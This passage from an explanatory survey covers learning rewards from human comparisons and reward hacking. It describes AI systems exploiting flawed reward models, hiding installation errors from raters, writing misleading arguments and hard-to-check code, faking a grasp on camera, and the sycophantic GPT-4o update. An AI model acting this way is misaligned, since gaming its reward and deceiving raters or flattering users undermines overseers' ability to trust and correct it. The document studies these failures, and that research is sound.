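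MacGlashan and colleagues report that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that small changes can't improve, when the rater's feedback depends on what the agent currently does. They also used COACH to teach several behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) lists navigation and following among them. A rater can still mislead COACH by misjudging the agent's current behaviour.

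Comparisons avoid much of this problem because a rater's standards can rise without making the labels contradict each other. Early in training, a rater might prefer a crawl to a twitch, and later prefer a shuffle to a crawl. Both answers fit the same ranking.

### Judging decisions instead of rewards

Raters may also judge how well the agent acted, while the Bradley-Terry formula assumes they judge how much reward the clip contains. Suppose a delivery robot loses 1 point per step and starts 10 steps from its destination. In one clip it takes five steps towards the destination, and in another it takes five steps away. Both clips total −5, so the formula predicts that a rater will choose each clip half the time, but almost anyone would choose the first.

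Knox and colleagues proposed a different formula in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, the 2022 paper that also proved the earlier result about rewards that differ by a constant. It replaces a clip's total reward with its regret, which measures how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results,

regret = best total possible from the start − (reward in the clip + best total possible from the end)

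From the robot's starting point, the best total is −10. After five steps in the right direction, the best it can still get is −5, so the regret is −10 − (−5 − 5) = 0. After five steps in the wrong direction, it needs 15 more steps, so the regret is −10 − (−5 − 15) = 10. The formula predicts that the rater will choose the clip with less regret.

The two formulas can also rank a pair of clips in opposite orders. Suppose one agent collects 5 of 9 available points, while another collects the only 2 available, and both end in equally good positions. The first clip has more reward but a regret of 4, compared with 0 for the second. A rater who wants to credit good play may choose the second clip, and the usual reward model will then raise the predicted reward of a place where there is little to gain.

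Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted real people's choices better than total reward in a simple grid world. The reward functions they learned using regret also led to better policies. But regret is harder to use, because calculating it requires knowing the best behaviour under a reward that is still being learned.

Researchers can change what raters do instead of changing the model of the raters. Christiano and colleagues partly dealt with the mismatch this way by telling raters to judge only what happened in the clip.

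### Wrong assumptions about a person's options

A choice is evidence of what someone wants only if they knew about the alternatives. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. A robot that knew the shopper had noticed only one pack would learn nothing from the choice about which pack they preferred.

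This problem mainly affects demonstrations, because the agent has to guess which options the demonstrator could carry out and had thought of. In a comparison, the only options are the two clips on the screen.

Freedman and colleagues simulated the problem in four grid worlds where a demonstrator had to reach a goal and avoid lava. They varied which routes the demonstrator could choose from and which routes the robot assumed were available. In most cases, the wrong assumption didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to lower its true reward. The robot lost the most reward when it wrongly assumed the demonstrator could take the best route and also left out routes the demonstrator did have. Its average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the routes it assumed included every route the demonstrator had.

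In the worst case, the demonstrator picks the better of two poor routes, but that route is the worst one on the robot's list. The robot then concludes that the demonstrator likes long journeys and lava, when the demonstrator dislikes both. Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should assume a large set of options to make this case less likely. Their simulated demonstrators mostly had randomly chosen options, so the results don't show how often real people cause this error.

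### How accurate must the model of a person be?

No model of human behaviour is exactly right, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the learned reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studied this for demonstrations, not for comparisons. The learner assumes a model of how the demonstrator acts and picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most likely under that model.

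Their first result is that when actions can vary continuously, like a steering angle, a demonstrator can differ from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount and still cause a huge error in the inferred reward. This can happen if the demonstrator's behaviour differs from the model only at the exact actions in the recordings. Suppose that under one particular reward, a certain angle is a billion times more likely than the model predicts, but only within a range one-trillionth as wide as all the possible angles. This shifts only about 0.001 of the total probability, so the demonstrator acts almost exactly as the model predicts. But if the recording contains that angle, the learner misses strong evidence for that reward.

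A real person is unlikely to have a bias that falls on precisely the recorded actions. The second result rules out such cases by requiring strong log-concavity. Roughly, as the reward changes, the logarithm of an action's probability must follow a curve with a single peak and bend downwards at least at a fixed rate, c. In general, an action that has become less likely as the reward changes can't become more likely again as the change continues. Under this condition,

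average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × error in the human model

The error in the human model is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the situations the demonstrator visits. If c is 0.5 and the model error is 0.01, the average squared error in the reward is at most 0.04. Halving the model error halves that limit. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which the condition fails.

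They also tested the relationship with 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players' combined recordings, then gradually changed the assumed model of the players from near-perfect play to that policy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the only unknown part of the reward was the landing pad's location, and a reward for a real task could go wrong in many more ways.

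### When knowing a bias helps

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that a demonstrator's bias can even make their goal easier to infer, if the learner knows about the bias. In one driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged between two cars whether they cared a little or a lot about speed. Short-sighted drivers merged if they cared a little but went off the road to overtake if they cared a lot, so their actions revealed more about how much speed mattered to them.

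The learner had to identify the driver's reward from four possibilities. It gave the correct one a probability of about 25%, no better than guessing, when the drivers were most far-sighted, and typically about 50% when they were most short-sighted. In smaller simulated tasks, nearly every type of bias improved inference at some strength, although many strengths made it worse.

An unrecognised bias can badly mislead a learner. If a short-sighted person takes a small nearby reward without considering a larger one further away, a learner that assumes they planned ahead will infer that they value the larger reward little more than the smaller one. Chan and colleagues found that treating biased people as rational apart from random errors could be worse than learning nothing from them. They also found that knowing the type of bias often helped greatly, even when the learner misjudged its strength.

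All of these demonstrators were simulated, so the researchers knew both the bias and the true reward. In the ball example, an engineer who knew about the bonus could subtract 2 from A, which would rank B above A again. The engineer couldn't tell from the comparisons alone that this correction was needed, because someone who really wanted the agent to hit the ball could give the same answers. To tell the two cases apart, the engineer would need other evidence, such as the rater's own account of the goal or their answers on a game whose true reward is known.

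## Why must people keep judging while the agent trains?

A reward model can be wrong even if every label is right, because the labels cover only behaviour the agent has already shown. For example, a robot learning to walk may so far have only twitched and fallen. The rater correctly prefers the clips in which it leans to the right, and the reward model learns to reward leaning. Training then makes the robot lean further than it did in any clip the rater saw, and the reward model's predictions for those postures are guesses.

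When the predicted reward for a behaviour is too low, the agent mostly avoids that behaviour, so the error does limited harm. Overestimates do more harm because training makes the overestimated behaviour more common, since repeating it earns more predicted reward. Researchers call the result reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the predicted reward without achieving what people wanted.

### Why training favours overrated behaviour

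Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 equally good behaviours, and each prediction has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are right on average, but the highest one is typically about 3.2 too high, because a large error put it at the top. With 10 behaviours it would be about 1.5 too high, and with a million about 4.9.

This agent loses nothing, since all its options are equally good. The harm comes when predictions are less reliable for some behaviours than for others. Suppose 900 familiar behaviours are worth 1 each, with prediction errors of about 0.1, and 100 unfamiliar ones are worth 0, with errors of about 1. The highest prediction will be around 1.3 for a familiar behaviour and around 2.5 for an unfamiliar one, so the agent will choose an unfamiliar behaviour that is worth 0.

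### Labels gathered only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when simulated raters give all their labels at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

The researchers attribute this to the reward model having captured only part of the true reward. An untrained Pong player misses most balls, so early clips show many mistakes and few good shots. A reward model fitted to those clips can correctly penalise a missed ball but give little extra reward for a winning shot. An endless rally then earns as much reward as a win. The simulated rater made no mistakes, so better judgment at the start would not have helped.

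In their main experiments, Christiano and colleagues collected labels throughout training. For each Atari game, the rater first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained agent. The rate of new comparisons then fell to half its initial level after 5 million frames and to a tenth after 45 million. The reward model also learned from only the latest 3,000 labels, which kept a large number of old labels from outweighing the new ones.

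### Training on a frozen reward model

In a different test, Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the most successful run in each of their nine Atari games and stopped updating it. Each model had learned from 6,800 simulated labels. They then used the frozen model to train a new agent from scratch. This should have made learning easier, because the new agent had a finished reward model from its first step.

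The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was trained alongside them. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose sharply while the actual score fell steeply.

One weakness of the reward models was that they tracked the game's score less closely over 25 steps than over longer stretches, and Ibarz and colleagues link this poor timing to the exploits. For example, if a model gives the reward slightly before the character picks up a treasure, an agent could collect the reward, back away and approach again. The people rating the first agent would have seen and marked down any such trick that it used often, but a new agent can find tricks that the first one never tried.

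Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When labelling continued, the score sometimes dropped temporarily as the predicted reward rose, especially when some labels were wrong. Periodic labelling was enough. The human raters labelled clips about every six hours, and the agent took roughly 1.2 million steps between sessions.

### What fresh labels can and cannot repair

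Once an agent repeats an exploit, clips of it reach the rater. Suppose the reward model gives the exploit a total of 5 and an ordinary good clip a total of 1. It predicts a 98% chance that the rater will choose the exploit. If the rater chooses the other clip, the loss is about 4, and training sharply lowers the exploit's predicted reward. The agent uses an exploit more often when its predicted reward is higher, so the rater sees it sooner.

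The 10% allowance for random answers slows this repair because it shrinks the correction from that one label to about a quarter of its size. The repair may take several answers, from the same rater or from different ones.

Fresh labels can't correct an exploit that never appears in the clips. If the exploit takes up 1% of the agent's time and the software picks 50 pairs of clips at random, there is about a 63% chance that at least one clip shows it. At 0.01% of the agent's time, the chance is only 1%. Rare behaviour with serious consequences can therefore go unnoticed for a long time. Picking clips on which several reward models disagree won't help if all the models give the same behaviour too high a reward.

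The rater must also recognise the exploit as bad. For example, more labels from the people who penalised deaths in Montezuma's Revenge would only have made the agent more passive. And a rater can't penalise an exploit that looks like success on the screen.

### How true reward rises and then falls

Researchers had often seen reward hacking in language models but had seldom measured it, because measuring it takes a great many human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and treated its scores as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers fitted smaller reward models to 90,000 of them.

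Gao and colleagues then optimised a language model's answers against a smaller reward model, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. With both methods, the true reward rose to a peak and then fell, while the predicted reward kept rising. They call this over-optimisation.

They measured how far optimisation had moved the answers from the starting policy by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. For best-of-n, KL is ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 when n is 1,000. If d is the square root of KL, the true reward R followed these curves:

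best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the early gains and β the later decline. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for instance, best-of-n would reach its highest true reward, 1.25, at a distance of 2.5 and lose the whole gain by a distance of 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

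Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true reward mainly to answers unlike any in the labelled data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Random error in the predictions can't explain the fall. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of the true reward, true reward still rises with predicted reward on average, but by less than predicted. When the errors vary as much as the true reward does, it rises by half as much as predicted.

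More labels and larger reward models both reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Using four times as many labels helped substantially, but going over the same labels four times did not help. A larger policy did not over-optimise more, although the experiments compared only two sizes.

The set-up measures only how far a reward model departs from the labels, so it misses human errors that make the labels differ from what the raters really want.

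*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. But the curve is not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model's only error is to add the same constant to every answer's score, its ranking is perfect and best-of-n can't do harm. It also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true reward can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then improve, depending on the conditions.

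### How much do repeated rounds of labelling help?

Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of fresh labels. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each with a newly trained reward model, the final true reward should be higher than with a single round by β × d × ln(k). Each doubling of the rounds would add the same amount, so going from four to eight would help only as much as going from one to two. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which the researchers had not tested.

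Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of feedback and training with small language models. In each round, a large reward model simulated the rater, comparing answers that the latest policy gave to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model and a new policy. In the first round, true reward fell sharply and became negative once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive even when the policy moved far from its starting point.

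Only part of this gain came from having more labels. One version discarded the old labels each round, so its reward model had no more labels in the fourth round than in the first, yet it still avoided the collapse. Keeping every label worked better still. Christiano and colleagues instead kept only the latest 3,000, but they were training one agent continuously, whereas Wolf and colleagues restarted the policy in each round of this test. Neither study compared the two choices on robots.

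Improvements shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four. The timing of the correction also mattered, because a policy carried over from round to round instead of restarted could not recover from earlier over-optimisation. Its average true reward was no higher than zero in the last two rounds. Its answers had become less varied, which left the new reward model fewer good alternatives to reinforce. The Atari agents of Ibarz and colleagues did recover from their drops, so early damage isn't always permanent.

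### Why an accurate reward model can train a bad policy

Engineers commonly test a reward model by holding back some comparisons and counting how many it predicts correctly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) show in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that this test can be misleading. They fitted reward models to more than 52,000 simulated comparisons in each of three robot-arm tasks, then trained some agents on the learned rewards and others on the true ones.

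| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards rated the bad policies above the good ones, so the training algorithm was not at fault. In the first task, the arm folded up and spun very fast. The reward model correctly ranked a folded arm below one that reached the target, but it gave a very high reward to a folded arm that spun.

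In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon backwards was therefore correlated with success, and the reward model learned to reward that direction instead of closeness to the mouth. As a result, the agent carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. The held-out comparisons could not reveal the mistake because they came from the same kind of recordings.

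*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of a system that produces output A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the learned rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The reward model correctly ranks A above B but wrongly puts C at the top. If someone draws pairs of different outputs at random, 92% of them will be A and B, so the model scores 92% on the usual test. But a policy trained to maximise this reward will always produce C, and average quality will drop from 0.74 to 0.4.

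A better test of the reward model would use comparisons of the agent's current behavior, so people would have to keep judging while the agent trains. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) also warn, in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, that accuracy measured on another policy's outputs can mislead.

In the opposite failure, the reward model ranks behaviors perfectly but the agent hardly learns. For example, a reward model might give a robot 10 for walking and between 0 and 0.001 for each kind of fall, in the correct order. A robot that can only fall receives almost identical rewards whatever it does, so it has very little to learn from. The main result of Razin and colleagues, proved for language models, is that the minimum training time grows as the variance of the rewards for the policy's likely outputs shrinks. If that variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum is about ten times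 longer.

In their experiments, a learned reward sometimes trained a better policy than the true reward did, because it gave the policy's likely answers more widely spread scores. This might also help explain why training on 1,400 simulated comparisons slightly outperformed training on the true reward in the 2017 robot tasks, though nobody has tested this explanation there.

### Limiting how far the agent moves

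Another way to reduce reward hacking is to keep the agent near behaviour that people have judged. Language-model training usually lowers the reward as the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one grows. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty worked no better than stopping training early, although they caution the result may depend on their settings.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that the usual penalty measures the wrong thing because it compares the actions that two policies take, and small differences in action can add up. A car that steers one degree further left at every moment acts almost normally but soon leaves the road. They instead compare how often each policy reaches each situation, using chi-squared divergence, which grows faster than KL divergence when the agent spends more time in situations that the starting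 policy rarely reaches. If an agent is always in a situation that the starting policy reaches 0.1% of the time, KL divergence is about 6.9 and chi-squared divergence is 999.

They prove that a suitable penalty of this kind guarantees an improvement in true reward if the learned and true rewards are correlated for the starting policy's behaviour. It also prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar regulation, and with a language model. But it requires a starting policy worth staying close to, such as a language model that has learned from human-written examples. A robot that has only learned to twitch doesn't have such a policy.

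Engineers can also change the reward during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The paper's remedy is to feed the reward model information about the policy's internal state. The reward model's predictions then change as the policy does, but it gets no new information about what people want.

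In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied language models that learn from an AI judge, which marks each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger AI judge marked the models' answers to a separate set of questions. On medical questions, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from the training judge climbed to 72%. On science questions, the score from the stronger judge fell 21.5 percentage points from its peak.

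Ignoring a random half of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to 16.4 points, since the same trick no longer earned a reward every time, but the decline continued. The stronger judge cost 20 times as much as the training judge, too much to score every answer, but occasional checks with it were enough to show when further training had begun to do harm.

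## What happens when the agent does things the rater cannot check?

In a 2017 experiment, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects while people judged its behaviour on video. The agent learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Raters couldn't easily judge depth from a flat image, and from that angle a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

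The raters had chosen the clip that looked more like a grasp, which was sensible given what they could see. More labels, early or late in training, would only have reinforced the mistake. Giving the reward model the exact position of the hand would not have helped either. The model could then have distinguished a real grasp from a false one, but no label would have trained it to score the real one higher.

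The white lines worked because someone noticed the trick and knew what information was missing. Both are harder when the agent's work is long, complicated, or out of the rater's sight.

### Judging from an incomplete record

Most theory about learning from comparisons assumes that the rater sees everything that matters. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that assumption. They point out that someone who rates a chatbot's answer often hasn't seen the web pages the chatbot used to write it. In their model, the rater sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the clip by the reward it probably earned:

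apparent value = sum of (rater's probability for each possible course of events × its true total reward)

The rater then chooses between clips according to the usual Bradley-Terry formula, but using their apparent values instead of their true ones. Lang and colleagues show that if the same events always look the same to the rater, ordinary training with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest average apparent value.

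In one example, an agent installs the drivers for a graphics card and may then try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for general computing. The rater sees only a log of messages. The agent can run the CUDA installation normally, which records success or failure, or add a command that discards error messages. A hidden failure is slightly worse than a visible one because the user doesn't find out.

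Suppose that when the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped there or to have hidden a failed installation. The apparent value of such a log is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2.

| What happened after the drivers were installed | What the log shows | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Two successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, with the error recorded | One success, one error | −4 | −4 |
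| The agent stopped | One success | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA failed, with the error hidden | One success | −5 | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, running it normally is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4), or 3.5, and the rater gives it the same value. Hiding errors is worth only 3, but the rater values it at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2), or 4.5. Training therefore produces an agent that hides its errors, even though the rater dislikes hidden errors and suspects them half the time.

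A more suspicious rater would prevent this. Hiding errors looks better to the rater whenever their suspicion that a short log conceals a failure is below 5 / (5 + r), where r is the extra harm done by concealing a failure. Here r is 1, so the rater would have to be more than 83% sure. If r were 5, anything above 50% would be enough. Lang and colleagues trained agents on simulated judgments with different values of r and suspicion, and the agents switched from hiding errors to recording them exactly where the formula predicted.

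The problem would also disappear if the rater knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly about it. Such a rater would know that an agent that always attempts the installation and hides its errors produces a short log only when it fails, and so would see how bad hiding errors is. Real raters have to guess at the policy, and their guesses can go out of date as training changes it. A rater who has mostly seen agents stop after the drivers can reasonably assume that a short log means the agent stopped there, but that assumption becomes unreliable once the agent learns to hide errors.

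### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with the best one available. They measure overestimation as the amount by which an attempt's apparent value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't, and underestimation as the amount by which the apparent value falls short of the true value. They average each measure over all of a policy's attempts.

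A policy shows deceptive inflation if it causes more overestimation and has a higher apparent value than the best policy. The agent that hides its errors fits this definition, with an average overestimation of 1.5, compared with zero for the policy that records them. The definition requires only that the rater's false beliefs help the policy score well, whether or not the agent intends this.

A policy shows overjustification if raters underestimate it less than they underestimate the best policy, but its true value is lower. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser going through last week's work in detail. The adviser learns more about the work, but this is a poor use of the meeting because a 15-minute summary would leave time to plan the next steps.

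The software example produces overjustification when the rater is very suspicious and CUDA is unlikely to install. Suppose the installation works only 10% of the time and the rater is 90% sure that a short log hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1, but the rater values its log at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Attempting the CUDA installation and logging the result is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore produces an agent that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because the error message shows the rater that the agent isn't hiding anything.

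By the main theorem, a trained policy must show at least one of these failures when three conditions hold. First, what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Second, the trained policy has the highest possible apparent value but is not truly the best. Third, the policy it is compared with is truly the best but does not have the highest apparent value.

The reason is short. On average,

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

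The trained policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. Only the last two terms can account for this, so the trained policy must cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Deceptive inflation is more overestimation together with a higher apparent value, and overjustification is less underestimation together with a lower true value.

Trust and suspicion can each cause problems in the same task. In another example, an agent can try to install NumPy, a Python library, and the installation works half the time. The log normally shows no output when it succeeds. The agent can also ask for a detailed log, which the user would rather not read. If the rater is 90% sure that no output means success, training produces an agent that doesn't install NumPy at all, a policy that shows both failures at once. If the rater is only 10% sure, the agent installs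 NumPy but produces the unwanted log to prove it.

The theorem gives no estimate of how often real raters' beliefs lead to either failure, or how much damage results. It also applies to methods such as DPO, because removing the separate reward model doesn't let the rater see more. The theorem assumes that the rater's view depends only on what happened, but it might also depend on how the agent describes what happened, for example if an agent that manages someone's savings also writes the report on how they are doing.

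### Correcting for what the rater couldn't see

Lang and colleagues propose to build the rater's limited view into the reward model. The training method works out what the rater would have believed after seeing each log, then searches for rewards that would explain the rater's choices given those beliefs. It does not assume that the rater responded to the true reward.

Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of the two software examples. Ordinary training found the best policy in none of them, and the corrected method found it in three. They attribute one of those three successes to luck, because their theory predicts that the comparisons alone couldn't determine which policy was best there.

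The failure came in the first version of the CUDA example, where the rater's suspicion was 50%. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors, so the rater's choices depend only on the average reward of those two cases. If the rater thinks them equally likely, rewards of 10 for both give the same average as 20 for success with errors hidden and 0 for success with errors recorded. A method that selects the second pair will train the agent to hide errors, even though its model of the rater is correct. In the NumPy example, the comparisons contain enough information, and the corrected method worked with both the trusting and the suspicious rater.

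The method also requires a model of what each rater would believe after every possible view, and beliefs differ from person to person. It is doubtful that raters even have such beliefs about a complex task, since nobody considers everything that might have happened inside a computer. Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only raters' expectations about the features they care about, such as whether the program works. They also prove that when the comparisons determine the rewards, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

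Other remedies change what the rater knows. Engineers could pay for a full inspection of some attempts and combine those judgments with cheaper ones based on the log. The rater could also question the agent about what it did, but that would require a way to get true answers. Researchers call this problem eliciting latent knowledge, and Lang and colleagues describe it as unsolved. Their plainest recommendation is to show raters everything relevant where possible.

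### Can training make wrong answers more convincing?

Raters can also miss information that is on the screen if they don't have enough time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with real people on two language-model tasks.

In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,750 words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and wrote an argument for its choice. Raters saw the passage, the question, both answers and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. They would have had to read 1,250 words a minute to finish the passage in that time, which is several times faster than most people read.

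In the second task, the model wrote a program to solve a difficult problem. Raters had 10 minutes to decide whether the program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. It counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's official tests. Problems had an average of 34 tests each.

The raters had relevant backgrounds but too little time to judge these outputs reliably. The 35 people who judged the reading questions were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. The 10 who judged programs were computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

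Wen and colleagues first trained each model to imitate human examples, then trained it further by reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on comparisons of chatbots by users of the website Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, a program received a reward of 1 if it passed the two easiest official tests and 0 otherwise. This rule was meant to imitate raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

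People then judged 250 outputs from before this further training and 250 from after it, without knowing which were which. The last column of the table covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
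| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three. In the first row, raters ended up wrong more often than a coin toss would be.

Lack of effort doesn't explain why the raters did worse. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the agent's training, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs, 558 seconds compared with 540. The decline was also widespread, with 71% to 90% of raters making more errors after training, depending on the task and reward.

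The raters' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training. Before training, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model might begin an argument by defending one answer and end it by defending the other. After training, the invented evidence was more plausible and the arguments were more consistent. In one case, made-up statistics persuaded a rater that the wrong answer was right.

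The wrong programs became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer parts that a rater could check separately. Raters had to rely more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the rater's first test. The program written after training passed only 26.8% of the official tests but all of the rater's.

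When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less often. The same training algorithm did no such harm with an accurate reward, which suggests that the flawed reward was the cause.

They also tried to catch the problem without human judges, using a probe, a small network that reads a language model's internal activity. In earlier research, a probe had almost perfectly detected flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. The probe did little better than guessing on the programs from this experiment.

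### The dispute over the missing text

Wen and colleagues present their result as a consequence of ordinary training practice. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll challenge this after examining the code. They argue that the reading experiment made honest success almost impossible, though they don't dispute that training on human approval can reward misleading people.

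During training, the software cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. When Chandna and colleagues checked the shortened passages with GPT-4o, it rated about 86% to 88% of them as lacking enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage, so it could not reward a correct answer over an equally persuasive wrong one.

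In their own rerun of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. With the general reward, the original model's accuracy had been about 52% before training and 50% after. Each question had two options, so the model did no better than guessing at either stage. The flat accuracy is therefore weak evidence about whether training favours persuasion when a model can find the right answer.

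Chandna and colleagues then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage and repeated the training with the general reward. They also switched to a newer language model that could read longer texts, and had it write out its reasoning before answering. As the predicted reward rose, accuracy now rose too, from 49% to 72%. A curve in their appendix starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%.

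A further run used the newer model and the written reasoning but withheld the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, which shows that the missing text was not the only cause of the original reward hacking. In their summary, Chandna and colleagues attribute that reward hacking "entirely" to the missing text, which is a stronger claim than this run supports. Their measure also counts reward hacking only when accuracy falls, so it would miss a model that grew more persuasive while its accuracy stayed the same. Only human raters could detect that change, and the rerun did not use any.

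The programming experiment is harder to dismiss. The software cut off roughly 30% to 35% of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is difficult to check. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat this experiment. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of their critique on the forum LessWrong, they say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect.

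That version includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who stand by their claim. They say that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check long sources, and that many developers can't afford to train on long texts. They describe their system as a model organism, a term from biology for a simple case that researchers use to study a wider problem.

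The original paper didn't mention that the reward model never saw the passage. The human raters did see it, so they were better placed to judge than the reward model that was supposed to stand in for them. The human results are still good evidence that a flawed reward can make a model's mistakes harder for attentive people to catch. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens when the agent has the information to do the task and the reward model can recognise success.

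### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Chandna and colleagues distinguish paid raters from ordinary users, and accept that training on users' feedback has already gone wrong in products. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. The updated model was sycophantic towards users, meaning that its answers were too focused on pleasing them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

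OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, each with its own weight. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press after an answer. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

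A user who asks for an opinion on a risky plan can see at once whether the answer is encouraging, but may not know for months whether it was good advice. By then, the user is no longer rating the answer. These raters can see the whole answer and know better than anyone whether they liked it, but they can't see its later effect on them. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

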